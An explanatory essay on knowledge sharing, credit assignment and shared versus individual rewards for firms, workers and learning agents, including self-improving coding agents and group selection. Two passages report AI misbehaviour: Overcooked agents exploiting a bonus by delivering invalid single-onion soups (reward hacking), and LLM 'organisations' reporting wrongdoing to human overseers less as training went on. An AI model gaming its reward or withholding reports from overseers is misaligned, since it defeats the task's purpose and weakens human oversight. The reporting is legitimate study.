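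Power looms had replaced handlooms by 1833. The important inventions of the 1840s and 1850s were all patented, as the model predicts, though other causes may have contributed. While the mills shared their discoveries, they were protected from one another's competition, but handloom weavers still lost out to them. Cooperation within a group of firms can leave people outside the group to bear the losses.

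Powell and Giannella (2010), in *Collective Invention and Inventor Networks*, describe such arrangements as relatively common in the nineteenth century, especially where an industry was concentrated in one area. Large corporate laboratories overshadowed them in the twentieth century.

### When joint research means more research

Firms can also decide together how much research to do. They might do more because they no longer worry about helping a rival, or less because they no longer worry about falling behind. In 1988 the economists Claude d'Aspremont and Alexis Jacquemin showed that the outcome depends on how much knowledge leaks between firms.

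In their model, two identical firms do research to cut their costs and then compete in selling the same product. If one firm cuts its own cost per unit by x, its rival's cost falls by βx without any effort by the rival. The spillover β runs from 0, when nothing leaks, to 1, when everything does. Suppose the price falls by 1 for each extra unit the two firms sell between them. When one firm cuts its cost by 1, their outputs change as follows:

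own output: + (2 − β) ÷ 3

rival's output: + (2β − 1) ÷ 3

A firm's research lowers its rival's costs, which is the 2β, but also makes the firm a stronger competitor, which is the −1. The two effects cancel out when β is one half. Research harms the rival when β is below one half and helps it when β is above. A firm acting alone ignores this effect, but two firms deciding together take it into account, so they do less research when it harms the rival and more when it helps.

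In a numerical example, the price is 180 minus total output, each unit initially costs 100 to make, and a firm pays 2x² for research that cuts its unit cost by x.

| Spillover β | Cut each firm pays for, deciding separately | Cut each firm pays for, deciding jointly | Total fall in each firm's cost, separately | Total fall in each firm's cost, jointly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 4.7 | 10.0 | 4.7 |
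| 0.5 | 7.6 | 7.6 | 11.4 | 11.4 |
| 1 | 5.0 | 11.4 | 10.0 | 22.9 |

When all research results leak, two firms that decide separately how much research to do each do half as much as firms whose results stay secret. But each firm also gets the other's results, so its costs still fall by 10, and it spends only 50 on research instead of 200. Free-riding here weakens the incentive to do research without making either firm less efficient. If the two firms decide jointly, their costs fall by more than twice as much.

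These figures depend on the generous assumptions that research always succeeds and that the two laboratories never find the same thing, so their results add up. They also depend on the leak being the same size however the firms organise their research. If a joint project made firms reveal what they would otherwise have kept secret, the right comparison would be joint research with β = 1 against separate research with β = 0. In this example, each firm would then pay for a cut of 11.4 instead of 10. That is only slightly more research, but costs would fall by over twice as much. The firms must also keep competing when they sell. If they also used their meetings to agree on prices, customers could lose what the research had saved.

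### Living off other people's experiments

The same problem is worse in groups with many members. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues point out that where innovation involves a lot of effort or risk, imitators may do better than innovators and replace them, until there is little left worth imitating. The anthropologist Alan Rogers published the classic model in 1988, and his conclusion is known as Rogers' paradox.

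Suppose that behaving in the right way for current conditions is worth 10, and that anyone can work out what is right at a cost of 4. These innovators always get 6. Imitators pay nothing and copy a random member of the previous generation, but there is a 10% chance in each generation that conditions have changed and the old behaviour is worthless. If p is the share of innovators, the chance that an imitator ends up with the right behaviour settles at:

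r = 0.9p ÷ (0.1 + 0.9p)

When almost everyone is an innovator, r is close to 0.9 and an imitator gets about 9. When half the members innovate, an imitator gets 8.2 and the average member 7.1. Imitators still do better than innovators, so they keep spreading, and increasingly they copy one another's outdated behaviour. They stop spreading when only one member in six innovates. At that point r is 0.6 and imitators get 6, the same as innovators, so everyone is as well off as if nobody had ever copied anyone.

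This is a social dilemma, because the group would do better with more innovators but each member gains by copying. The dilemma also depends on people copying without checking whether the behaviour works. Suppose everyone copies first, can check the copied behaviour without losing any payoff, and gives up 4 to find a better one only if it doesn't work. Nine times in ten they get 10 and otherwise 6, an average of 9.6. Shared knowledge then makes everybody much better off.

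Cleveland and Cornwall largely avoided the dilemma because experiments there were cheap. A firm that needed a furnace could try a slightly taller one for little extra money, and the engineer had a reputation to gain. But such experiments stop when firms stop building, and they are unlikely to produce an idea that requires years of expensive work before anyone can try it.

### How quickly a group should share

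Even if everyone keeps experimenting, sharing results can make them all try the same thing. Say ten engineers are designing a bridge, and after one day the best design is a beam. If everyone can see every result, all ten may be refining beams by the second day, and nobody is left to develop an arch.

David Lazer and Allan Friedman (2007) found this effect in computer simulations. Each agent copied a neighbour's solution if it was better than its own, and otherwise tried a small change. On problems with many local optima, groups in which everyone was connected to everyone improved fastest at first, then settled on a mediocre solution. Groups that passed information along slowly, for example down a line of agents, ended up with better solutions. On easy problems with a single peak, slow sharing had no advantage.

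Winter Mason and Duncan Watts (2012) ran 256 online experiments in which groups of 16 people searched a map for hidden oil, and each person could see their neighbours' results in a network. They had chosen a map that was supposed to favour networks that spread information slowly, but groups did better when information could cross the network in fewer steps.

In an experiment with people, Maxime Derex and Robert Boyd (2016) found that partially isolating members of a group from each other helped the group innovate. Participants developed a virtual medicine by combining ingredients, and the most complex remedies required combining products from separate lines of development. In fully connected groups, people copied whoever was doing best, and variety fell sharply. Groups of the same size with only partial connections kept more variety and found some complex remedies that the fully connected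 groups did not.

These findings conflict less than they seem to. Lazer and Friedman's agents copied automatically whenever a neighbour was ahead, whereas Mason and Watts's participants decided when to copy and when to keep looking. The problems also differ in how much a group loses by abandoning an idea. Someone searching a map for oil can jump to a distant spot at any time, so a group that has gathered around one well can still find a better one. A line of medicines takes many steps to build, and a group that drops it early has nothing to combine later. Similarly, an engineer can hang a roadway from an arch only if people have already developed both good arches and good cables.

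So fast sharing is probably best when one good discovery is useful to everyone at once, and slower or interrupted sharing when ideas need time to develop separately. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues reviewed a wider set of studies and also concluded that the best network depends on the task.

### Agents that learn from one another's experience

Learning programs can share more than people can. A program can send others its whole record of what it tried, including the failures, while a person who copies a neighbour sees only what the neighbour did and perhaps how well it went.

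*Social Network Structure Shapes Innovation* (2022) tested this with a method called SAPIENS. Each agent records the situation, its action, the reward and what happened next at each step, and learns by replaying these records. Agents also send some of their records to their neighbours in a network. Some networks stayed fixed. In others, agents spent most of the time sharing within small clusters, then had a phase of wider contact that spread experience between clusters.

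The tasks were deceptive, meaning the most obvious way to earn reward led away from the best solution. Two of them used Wordcraft, a game in which players combine items to create new ones, much like the virtual medicines. As with people, the best network depended on the task. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues cite the work as support for changing networks when discoveries build on earlier ones. They also warn that learning from others can't produce endless innovation by itself, because someone has to do a thing before anyone else can learn it.

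More recently, *Group-Evolving Agents* (Weng, Antoniades and colleagues, 2026) applied sharing to coding agents that rewrite themselves. Each agent consists of a language model and the software around it, such as tools for searching and editing files. The agent improves by rewriting this software, without retraining the language model. In an existing method, the Darwin Gödel Machine, one parent agent at a time examines its own record and produces a modified child, so the branches of the resulting family tree never exchange anything.

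Weng and colleagues had two parent agents pool their records before each produced a child agent. A record contained the changes made to the agent, its attempt at a task it failed, a log of every tool it used, and the test result. Another language model read both records and suggested improvements. The isolated method ran for twice as many rounds so both methods created the same number of agents. Partway through each run, the researchers replaced the agents' language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, with the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.5. Both methods switched at the same stage, so the switch shouldn't explain the gap between them, but it probably explains part of the rise from the starting scores.

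| | Start | Isolated branches | Pooled experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing faults in real software) | 20.0% | 56.7% | 71.0% |
| Polyglot (programming tasks in several languages) | 38.2% | 68.3% | 88.3% |

On SWE-bench, even the fifth-best agent with pooled experience scored 58.3%, higher than the best agent from the isolated branches. Weng and colleagues traced much of the improvement to nine additions to the agents' tools. The best agent with pooled experience had eight of them, and the best isolated agent had five. The other four also appeared under the isolated method, but in branches that its best agent didn't descend from. The best agent drew on 17 earlier agents with pooling and nine without.

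Pooling also sped up repairs. The researchers broke an agent's software and counted the rounds it took to recover. Agents paired with a working partner needed 1.4 rounds on average, compared with 5 for agents on their own.

The advantage on the benchmarks is large, but its cause is less certain. A full run on SWE-bench cost about $13,000, and the comparison appears to rest on one run of each method. The model suggesting improvements also had twice as much material to read when two agents pooled their records. Giving an isolated agent two of its own failures to learn from would have shown how much of the benefit came from a partner's different experience.

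The result is also consistent with Lazer and Friedman's warning about fast sharing. The archive grew to about 60 agents, but only two pooled their experience at a time, which is closer to Derex and Boyd's partly connected groups than to a group where everyone sees everything. Larger groups might combine more discoveries, or their members might all become alike.

These agents share what they learn, but the method still selects among them. It picks as parents the two agents with the highest value of:

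score = performance × √novelty

Novelty measures how much the set of tasks an agent can solve differs from the sets solved by the four agents most like it. An agent that solves 60% of tasks and has a novelty of 0.04 scores 0.12. One that solves 40% but has a novelty of 0.16 scores 0.16, so it becomes a parent first. Like MAP-Elites, the method protects some unusual candidates that a ranking by tasks solved would pass over.

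Any agent that runs and can do basic coding stays in the archive, so one that isn't chosen in one round can still be chosen later. The agents compete to be one of the two parents, but none can gain by hiding a useful tool from the others. Weng and colleagues didn't try choosing parents at random, which had worked surprisingly well in Gideoni and colleagues' mathematical searches. It therefore isn't clear how much of the improvement came from picking the better agents and how much from letting them share.

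## Paying each agent for its own results or for the team's

The Cornish engineers pooled what they knew but earned separate rewards. Whether a team does better when its members also share the reward depends on how their actions affect one another and on whether each member can learn from the team's result.

### Eight agents and one resource

Suppose eight agents can each use a common resource, such as a fishery. When k of them use it, each user earns 10 − k, and anyone who stays out earns nothing.

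| Users, k | Each user earns | Total | Total minus the total with one user fewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| 2 | 8 | 16 | 7 |
| 3 | 7 | 21 | 5 |
| 4 | 6 | 24 | 3 |
| 5 | 5 | 25 | 1 |
| 6 | 4 | 24 | −1 |
| 7 | 3 | 21 | −3 |
| 8 | 2 | 16 | −5 |

If each agent's reward is its own earnings, all eight join, because even the eighth user gets 2 instead of 0. The total is then 16, whereas five users would have produced 25. The sixth user earns 4 but reduces the other five users' earnings by 1 each, and its individual reward doesn't include that total loss of 5.

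A difference reward puts it back in. Each agent's reward is the team's total minus what the total would have been without that agent:

k(10 − k) − (k − 1)(11 − k) = 11 − 2k

The fifth user gets 1 and a sixth would get −1, so exactly five agents join. A shared reward, which gives every agent the total, creates the same incentive. The fifth agent raises everyone's reward from 24 to 25 by joining, and a sixth would lower it back to 24.

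More generally, suppose an action changes the agent's own results by o and everyone else's by e. An individual reward then changes by o, and the team's total by o + e. If o and o + e always have the same sign, an individual reward leads to the right choices and is usually easier to learn from. If they have opposite signs, as they do for the sixth, seventh and eighth users, an individual reward leads to the wrong choices. If o is zero, it gives the agent no guidance. A shared reward is better in the last two cases, provided the agents can learn from it.

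### Finding one agent's effect in the total

Learning agents face the problem of credit assignment. They don't start with the table above, so they have to find out by trial how joining changes the total, while the other agents are trying things too.

Suppose each of the other seven agents joins with probability ½. Joining then raises the total by 2 on average, from 21 to 23. But the total also varies with the others' choices, with a standard deviation of 4.6 when our agent stays out and 2.6 when it joins, so a rise of 2 is easy to miss in any single round. The difference reward also favours joining by 2 on average, but it is always 0 when our agent stays out. If our agent tries both options equally often, it needs four times as many trials with the shared reward as with the difference reward to measure the effect of joining as precisely.

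Now suppose there are ten such resources, each with its own eight agents, and all 80 agents receive the grand total. The nine groups that our agent can't affect add noise to its reward, and it now needs about 43 times as many trials as it would with a difference reward. The difference reward hasn't changed, because the other groups' results cancel out.

*Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems* (Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer, 1999) describes simulations of a larger problem of this kind. Each week, 168 agents each chose one of seven nights to visit a bar. A night with y visitors was worth y × e^(−y/6), which is highest with six visitors and close to zero with a large crowd. The best arrangement is six agents on each of six nights and the other 132 on the seventh, because this spoils only one night.

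| Each agent's reward | Weekly total in a typical run, week 2,000 |
|---|---|
| An equal share of its own night's value | 3.25 |
| The total for all seven nights | 6.01 |
| The total minus the total without that agent | 13.05 |

With individual rewards, the agents spread themselves evenly and overcrowded every night. Agents with a shared reward reached the best arrangement, but they took 6,500 weeks, more than 30 times as long as agents with a difference reward. In an easier version, where only one night counted, they took 1,250 weeks, five times as long as agents with a difference reward. A shared reward worked well in that version when there were few agents and became less effective as the number grew.

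*An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* names two qualities a reward needs. A reward is "factored" if the whole system benefits whenever the reward rises, and "learnable" if a learning program can easily find out how to raise it. A shared reward is factored but may be hard to learn from, while an individual reward is often easy to learn from but not factored. Neither quality makes the result fair. In the fishery, the highest total leaves three agents with nothing, and at the bar, the best week overall is bad for most customers.

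### Estimating what would have happened otherwise

A difference reward depends on what the team would have achieved without the agent, which nobody observes. At the bar, an agent can work this out from the attendance on its own night. Most tasks have no formula for this, so researchers have developed counterfactual methods, which estimate what would have happened if one agent had acted differently.

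A well-known method, COMA, trains a separate network called a critic to predict the team's reward from all the agents' actions. It then compares the predicted reward for an agent's actual choice with the average over the choices it might have made, holding the other agents' actions fixed. Suppose four others are using the fishery and the agent joins half the time. The total is 25 if it joins and 24 if it doesn't, an average of 24.5, so it gets a credit of +0.5 for joining and −0.5 for staying out. The critic's task grows quickly with the number of agents, since eight agents with ten possible actions each have 100 million combinations.

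*COSAC* (Deshmukh, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) does without a critic in teams that act in a fixed order, such as language models that each build on the previous one's work. It assumes that each agent's action adds some amount to the team's reward, and estimates those amounts by regression from the team's past runs. It then samples how the later agents would probably have responded to a different action, without running the task again. In simulated teams of 16, the average squared error in each agent's credit was a thirtieth of the error from giving everyone the same credit. In training language models to write Python code, the method reduced regret, the shortfall from the best possible reward, by 61% compared with shared credit. On science questions, it reduced regret by 17% compared with the best rival method that had no critic.

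Contributions aren't always additive. In the fishery, an additive model would give the eighth user the same credit as the first. Deshmukh and colleagues also tested a version that allows for interactions between pairs of agents. That version would fit the fishery exactly, because the total there is 9 for each user minus 2 for each pair.

### Two cooks and a counter

Individual rewards lead agents in the fishery to overfish. They can also lead agents to do too little of the work that shows up only in another agent's results.

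Overcooked is a simulated kitchen that researchers use to study teamwork. In one layout, a counter separates two cooks, who have to pass ingredients and dishes across it. Delivering a soup made from three onions earns a reward of 20. Agents new to the task almost never finish a soup by accident, so designers add bonuses for earlier steps. Putting an ingredient in the pot earns 3, picking up a dish when it is useful earns 3, and picking up a cooked soup earns 5.

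Urgun and Gungor (2026), in *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design*, changed who received these bonuses but kept the amounts the same. The return in the table is the delivery reward that the two agents together earned per episode.

| Who receives the bonuses | Average return |
|---|---|
| No bonuses | 0.0 |
| Both cooks, split equally | 65.6 |
| Only the cook who took the step | 0.4 |

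In all three versions the cooks split the reward of 20 for a delivery, so the cook who supplied the onions would gain 10 from each valid soup. That incentive had no effect until the pair had learned to make a valid soup, and a supplier with no share of the bonuses had little reason to keep passing onions. The pair also learned to exploit the bonus for picking up a cooked soup, which they received even if nobody had ordered that soup. In 150 test episodes, cooks trained with individual bonuses delivered 407 soups, all invalid, and 386 of these contained a single onion.

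Urgun and Gungor repeated the comparison with a more elaborate reward that a language model had written. When an onion went into the pot, one version gave 4.5 to the cook who put it there and 1.5 to the supplier, while the other gave all 6 to the cook. Shifting the supplier's 1.5 to the cook cut the return from about 68 to 0.4 and useful placements from 13.8 to 2.1 per episode.

Each version had only five training runs, and their returns varied widely, but sharing did better in every one. The finding applies only to programs that keep the agents' rewards separate. If a program adds the rewards together and trains every agent on the sum, it makes no difference who received them.

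A difference reward would also have credited the supplier. Without onions there is no soup, so the supplier's contribution to a delivery is the full 20, and so is the cook's. Their contributions add up to 40, twice what the team earned. In the fishery, the five users' contributions add up to 5, a fifth of what the team earned. A program can give rewards that don't add up to the team's earnings, because they are only numbers, but an employer paying out 40 on earnings of 20 would need another 20 from elsewhere.

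### Agents that stop sharing what they know

In *s3*, Jha, Faria and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect in language models. They gave each of four copies of a small model a private number between 1 and 99. The team succeeded if any copy submitted all four numbers in order, and the copies could message one another whenever they chose. Teams succeeded 93% of the time with a shared reward, compared with 13% when each copy earned a reward only for submitting a correct list itself.

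An agent that sends its number helps only its teammates. Under individual rewards, the agents increasingly read the others' messages before sending their own, and many eventually sent nothing. This was a social dilemma, because all four would have done better if everyone had shared. With a shared reward, about 80% of teams settled on the most efficient arrangement, in which each agent announces its number to everyone once. Nobody had programmed that arrangement, although the instructions included an example of such a message.

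In another task, it made no clear difference whether agents were rewarded individually or as a team. Four agents explored separate copies of the same maze, and the team succeeded when any of them found the exit. They could save time by telling one another which branches they had taken or finished. Jha and colleagues explain that the agents' interests don't conflict, since each can reach the exit alone and gains from its teammates' reports. But an agent doesn't gain directly from making a report, so it is puzzling that agents with individual rewards kept making them. Unlike the agents in the number task, they had begun with demonstrations that included messages, and the habit may have lasted. Jha and colleagues trained only one set of agents for each version, so the exact figures could change in a replication.

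### When some selfishness helps

A shared reward can do worse than a mix of shared and individual rewards, even in a social dilemma. In a simulated game called Cleanup, agents earn a reward of 1 for every apple they pick. Apples grow only if somebody cleans a polluted river, and cleaning earns no reward.

In *The Importance of Credo in Multiagent Learning*, Radke, Larson and Brecht (2023) put six agents into this game in three teams of two. Each agent's reward was a weighted mix of its own apples, its team's average and the average for all six. They tried 21 mixes and ran each eight times.

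| Own apples | Pair's average | Average of all six | Mean reward per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 100% | 230.3 |
| 40% | 60% | 0% | 249.8 |
| 20% | 80% | 0% | 299.4 |
| 20% | 0% | 80% | 305.5 |

Completely selfish agents did worst of all. But agents that were 20% selfish earned 33% more than agents that shared everything.

Selfishness didn't give them a better goal. The fully sharing agents were learning to maximise the very average on which they fell behind, and would have raised their own rewards by behaving as the partly selfish agents did. They failed to learn how. In a typical run, four of them cleaned the river while two picked just over 700 apples each. When the agents were 20% selfish, two cleaned and four picked about 600 each. (Four agents with 600 apples each would bring the average for six to 400, well above 305.5, so the run that the researchers illustrate was probably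 better than most.)

Radke and colleagues suggest that the fully sharing agents had trouble with credit assignment. They didn't test this directly, but the arithmetic is consistent with it. When six agents share everything, each gets ⅙ of the reward for an apple, whether it picked the apple or was standing in the river. With 20% selfishness, the picker gets 0.2 + 0.8 × ⅙ = 0.33 and each of the others gets 0.13. The difference lets the picker learn that picking was worthwhile, and the cleaners still get enough to keep cleaning.

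Members of the same group later studied how team size affects learning. *Towards a Better Understanding of Learning with Multiagent Teams* (Radke, Larson and colleagues, 2023) describes two opposing effects of sharing the average reward. A lone agent gets no reward at the moment it cleans the river, so it may never learn that cleaning leads to apples. An agent with teammates often gets a share of somebody else's apple while it is cleaning, which encourages it to continue. But as the team grows, the average depends less and less on what any one member does. The researchers proved that it eventually carries no information about a single agent's choices.

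In a very simple task with the same structure, a lone agent earned 25% of the best possible reward and a pair earned 66.5%. Larger teams fell further short of the best joint policy. In Cleanup, teams of two or four did best. A team of six had three cleaners, two of which mostly cleaned the same stretch of river.

The best mix of selfish and shared reward probably differs from task to task, and a designer may not know it beforehand. Radke and Tilbury (2023), in *Learning to Learn Group Alignment*, let each agent adjust its own mix during training. In preliminary results, agents that began with a poor mix moved to a better one and earned more reward as a group.

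### Teams of nine with no individual credit

Enough training can overcome much of the noise in a shared reward. Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026), in *Avalon-M1*, trained "organisations" of language models, each with a chief executive that could hire up to eight specialists. Every agent in an organisation received the same credit for the final result, with no estimate of what each had contributed. Over 200 rounds of training, the average score on 16 benchmarks rose from 46.3% to 51.8%. The developers of another system, Kimi K2.5, had trained only the agent in charge, partly because they thought it too hard to work out how much credit the others deserved.

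Zarov and colleagues had the program attempt each task 16 times and strengthen whatever the better attempts had in common. Jha and colleagues did the same with eight attempts. Comparing whole teams on the same task removes the noise caused by some tasks being easier than others. In each system, all the agents were copies of one network. A bigger team makes the reward noisier, but it also gives the network more examples to learn from, which probably makes up for some of the noise. The six agents in Cleanup learned separately, so they couldn't learn from each other's examples in this way.

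When Zarov and colleagues let a single agent think until it had written as much text as an organisation, it recovered about four-fifths of the organisation's advantage. Team size and the shared reward therefore don't account for everything the organisations achieved. The researchers didn't train a version with individual rewards, so their results show that a team of nine can learn from a shared reward, but not whether another reward would have taught it faster.

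### Free-riding on a team's pay

A program can give all eight agents in the fishery a reward of 25 each, but an employer with only 25 to pay out can't give eight people 25 each. If people divide what they earn, each gets only part of what their own effort adds but must make all of that effort. This tempts them to free-ride, which means doing less and living off the work of others.

Suppose four engineers form a partnership. An engineer who puts in effort a adds 10a to its income and loses the equivalent of a²/2 in tiredness and time. The partnership does best if each engineer works until the next unit of effort would take as much from her as it adds to income, which happens at a = 10. Income is then 400, and 200 is left after subtracting what the engineers lose. But if they split the income equally, each engineer gets only 2.5 for each unit of her effort and stops at a = 2.5. Income falls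 to 100, and the amount left after subtracting their losses falls to 87.5.

Bengt Holmström proved that no other way of dividing the income would solve the problem (Holmstrom (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*). His theorem applies when nobody can observe anyone else's effort, so pay can depend only on the team's output. Border (2004), in *Moral hazard in teams*, sets out the proof. Let sᵢ(x) be what member i receives when the output is x. Members will choose the effort that is best for the team only if each keeps the full value of any extra output, so sᵢ′(x) must equal 1 for everyone. With four members, these rates add up to 4. But the members have only the output to divide, so each extra dollar of output can raise their combined pay by only one dollar.

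This short version works only if pay changes smoothly with output, but Border also gives a proof for rules with sudden jumps. If output falls short, nobody knows who slacked, so the rule has to cut everyone's pay by enough to deter each of them. Those cuts add up to more than the lost output, which is impossible if members always divide everything they earn, because their total pay then falls only by the amount of output lost.

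An outsider who keeps the income when the team falls short can solve the problem. Say an owner promises each engineer 90 if income reaches 400, and nothing otherwise. An engineer who slacks would save at most 50 in effort but lose 90 in pay, so all four work fully. They receive 360 and the owner keeps 40. Holmstrom saw this as a reason firms with outside owners may do better than partnerships. But the scheme is fragile. An engineer who expects the other three to do nothing will do nothing too, because bringing in 400 alone would take more effort than the pay is worth.

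Holmstrom also considered paying people according to how they compare with one another. He concluded that this is useful only for the information it provides, and that "competition per se is worthless". For example, if bad weather slows every builder on a site, an employer can judge a builder's effort more reliably by comparing their output with another builder's than by looking at it alone. An employer who could measure the effect of the weather directly would not need the comparison. Lazear and Rosen defended contests on similar grounds.

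### Garment workers and fruit pickers

*Team Incentives and Worker Heterogeneity* (Hamilton, Nickerson and Owan, 2003) studied a garment plant that moved over three years from paying workers for their own pieces to paying groups for their joint output. Productivity rose by 14% on average, even though the theorem predicts that team pay will encourage free-riding.

Three details help explain why. The earliest teams gained most, and the gains shrank as more workers joined teams. Hamilton and colleagues take this as a sign that teams use collaborative skills that matter less when people work alone. The most productive workers also tended to join first, although many of them earned less as a result, which suggests that they valued something about teamwork besides the money. Among teams with the same average ability, those with a wider range of ability produced more, perhaps because the weaker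 members learned from the stronger ones or because the stronger ones pressed them to work harder.

The study can't separate the effect of the new pay from that of the new way of working, because the plant introduced both together. Workers also weren't assigned to teams at random, and people who expect to do well in a team are more likely to join one early. The study shows that free-riding need not outweigh the benefits of teamwork, but not that group pay would raise output among people who kept working separately.

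The economists Oriana Bandiera, Iwan Barankay and Imran Rasul (2005) studied a different change in pay on a British fruit farm. At first, a picker's pay depended on how her output compared with her co-workers' average. Partway through the season, the farm switched to a piece rate, which depended only on her own output. The average worker's productivity was at least 50% higher under the piece rate.

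Under relative pay, one picker's extra effort lowers the others' pay. Suppose ten pickers each pick 40 kg, and each earns £5 times her own output divided by the average output. If one picks 44 kg, the average rises to 40.4 kg, her pay rises to about £5.45, and everyone else's falls to about £4.95. If all ten pick 44 kg, they each earn £5 again for more work, so the pickers as a group do best by going slowly.

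That is roughly what happened. The farm had made its workers compete, and they cooperated at the farm's expense by picking slowly. They held back more when they worked alongside friends, but only when they could see one another, so kindness alone can't explain it. More likely, each went slowly because the others could tell if she didn't.

The researchers compared the same people under both schemes, so the result can't come from the farm hiring better pickers. But all of them switched at the same time, so something else that changed during the season could account for part of the rise. The comparison is evidence that a competitive incentive can do much worse than an individual one when the competitors know each other, but it doesn't involve team pay.

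In *Team Incentives and Lower Ability Workers*, Freeman, Pan and colleagues ran an experiment comparing three ways to divide a team's earnings: equally, in proportion to each member's output, or all to the best performer. People who shared equally produced more than people in the winner-takes-all version. They also produced about as much as people paid in proportion to their output, even though free-riding should have been easiest in this experiment, because nobody's task depended on anyone else's.

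### When a shared reward works better

The case for paying agents for the team's results is strongest when their work is interdependent. The onion supplier and the number-holders both had to do things that paid off only in somebody else's results. Interdependent work can also discourage free-riding among people. *The O ring theory*, an economic model named after the part that failed in the space shuttle Challenger, deals with products that one person's mistake can ruin. If anyone on such a team shirks, the whole team loses its pay, so a shirker can't profit from the others' efforts.

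When agents can do well without coordinating, sharing the reward may change little. In *Investigation of Independent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Multi-Agent Environments*, Lee, Ganapathi Subramanian and Crowley (2021) trained pairs of agents to shoot aliens in the video game Space Invaders. The agents learned about as well from their combined score as from separate scores. With only two players, who could both see the whole game, credit assignment was not much of a problem.

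Side effects on others, as in the fishery, are another reason to share rewards, but a fee can also deal with them. If the agents kept their individual rewards and paid a fee of 4.5 to use the resource, the fifth user would gain 0.5 by joining and a sixth would lose 0.5, so five would join. But somebody has to know the right fee, just as somebody has to know the formula for a difference reward.

A shared reward also leaves out side effects on anyone outside the team. Zarov and colleagues tested whether the agents in their organisations would report wrongdoing to human overseers. The agents almost always refused to take part in harmful actions, but during training they came to report less to people in two of the three situations. The researchers suspect this was because training didn't reward such reports, but they haven't tested that explanation.

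Sharing is also useful when nobody can measure contributions separately. A farm can weigh each picker's fruit, so it has little need for team pay, but weighing a finished soup doesn't show how much each cook contributed. *Joint Production in Teams* shows that even then, a team can usually avoid the problem in Holmström's theorem if its output has enough measurable dimensions. For three or more people who each choose only how hard to work, two dimensions are generally enough, such as the quantity and quality of what they make. Roughly, shirking by different people then affects the measurements differently, so the team can cut one member's pay and give the money to the others.

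A shared reward works less well in large teams because each person's share of the pay shrinks and each learning agent's effect on the total becomes harder to detect. *Scaling up Energy-Aware Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Mission-Oriented Drone Networks* (2026) reports that simulated drones completed more of their missions with individual rewards than with a shared one, and attributes this to the difficulty of seeing each drone's contribution. The gap was smaller when tasks were plentiful and rewards came easily. Rasmusen (1990) argues that small teams of people have an advantage over large ones when individual contributions are hard to assess, because they can design contracts that encourage more effort and attract more talented workers.

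An organisation can grow without spreading its rewards more thinly if it shares them within small teams. In Cleanup, six agents in three pairs came within about 2% of the best result when they shared 80% of their reward within their pair and nothing with the other pairs. Most often, two of the pairs each had one member cleaning the river, which was enough to grow apples for all six agents.

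## Cooperation inside groups, selection between them

A shared reward can make a team cooperate, but somebody has to set up the team and choose the reward. Nobody did this for ants or early human tribes. A defender of competition can therefore reply that cooperation is itself a product of rivalry between groups, because groups whose members helped one another beat the others. *Group-Level Selection Increases Cooperation in the Public Goods Game* (Eckel, Fatas and colleagues, 2016) traces this idea to Darwin, who thought that tribes whose members helped one another would defeat most other tribes.

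Francois, Fujiwara and van Ypersele (2018) set out a strong version of the reply in *The Origins of Human Pro-Sociality*. In the theory they test, free-riders always threaten to spread inside a cooperative group, so wherever people cooperate, groups must still be competing to some degree. If they are right, sharing rewards within a team only shifts the competition to the level of teams.

According to *Ronald Fisher and group selection*, some biologists before the mid-1960s explained behaviour by "the good of the group", suggesting for instance that a species might breed less to save food for later. But an animal that breeds as fast as it can will leave more young than its restrained neighbours, so restraint should disappear from the group.

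### Losing in each group and winning overall

Cooperators can do worse than defectors in every group and still become more common overall. Suppose there are two groups of ten. Each defector has 1 + 5 × (share of cooperators in the group) offspring, each cooperator has one fewer than a defector in the same group, and offspring behave like their parents.

| | Group A | Group B | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
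| Cooperators before | 8 of 10 (80%) | 2 of 10 (20%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| Offspring per cooperator | 4 | 1 | 3.4 |
| Offspring per defector | 5 | 2 | 2.6 |
| Cooperators after | 32 of 42 (76%) | 2 of 18 (11%) | 34 of 60 (57%) |

In each group, defectors have one more child than cooperators. But everyone does better in group A, where most cooperators live, than in group B, where most defectors live.

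The replicator equation treats a population as a single pool. The multilevel Price equation, named after George Price, splits the change into a part between groups and a part within them. For groups that start out the same size:

w̄ × Δp̄ = Cov(W, P) + E(W × ΔP)

P is the share of cooperators in a group, W is the group's average number of offspring per member, and p̄ and w̄ are the population averages of P and W. Δ is the change over one generation. In words, the change in the cooperators' overall share, multiplied by the population's average number of offspring, equals the covariance between a group's share of cooperators and its average number of offspring, plus the average change in the cooperators' share within groups, weighted by W.

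In the example, W is 4.2 in group A and 1.8 in group B, so w̄ is 3. The covariance is 0.36 and the average change inside the groups is −0.16. They add up to 0.20, and dividing by 3 gives a rise of 0.067, from 50% to 57%.

The rise doesn't last if the groups stay apart. Group A soon makes up nearly the whole population, and the share of cooperators inside it keeps falling. Cooperators' overall share peaks at about 64% in the third generation and drops to 9% by the tenth. To keep the covariance positive, the population has to form new groups that differ in how many cooperators they contain.

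Shuffling everyone at random into new groups of ten isn't enough for cooperation to spread here. A cooperator adds 5 × ⅒ = 0.5 to its own offspring by raising its group's share of cooperators, but gives up 1. It has more offspring than a defector only if it also has more cooperators around it than the defector does. That can happen if relatives stay together, if cooperators seek each other out, or if members of one successful group found the next ones.

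### Hens that stopped killing each other

Hens in a shared cage peck one another, sometimes to death, and farmers trim their beaks to limit the damage. Breeding from the hens that lay the most eggs can make the pecking worse. According to *Shifting the Level of Selection in Science*, the most productive hens in a coop are also the most aggressive, so their daughters harm one another and the coop may produce fewer eggs.

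*Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages* (Muir, 1996) describes a breeding program that began in 1982 with a line of White Leghorns. Muir housed each sire family, the offspring of one father, in its own cage, then either bred from the whole family or rejected it.

| Selected line, in shared cages | Generation 2 | Generation 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Annual mortality | 68% | 8.8% |
| Days survived in the year | 169 | 348 |
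| Eggs per 100 hens per day | 52 | 68 |
| Eggs per hen housed | 91 | 237 |

The last row counts hens that died during the year, so it rises when hens live longer as well as when they lay faster. At the old rate of laying, a hen that lived 348 days would have laid about 181 eggs, so most of the gain came from survival. Much of the improvement in survival had happened by the third generation.

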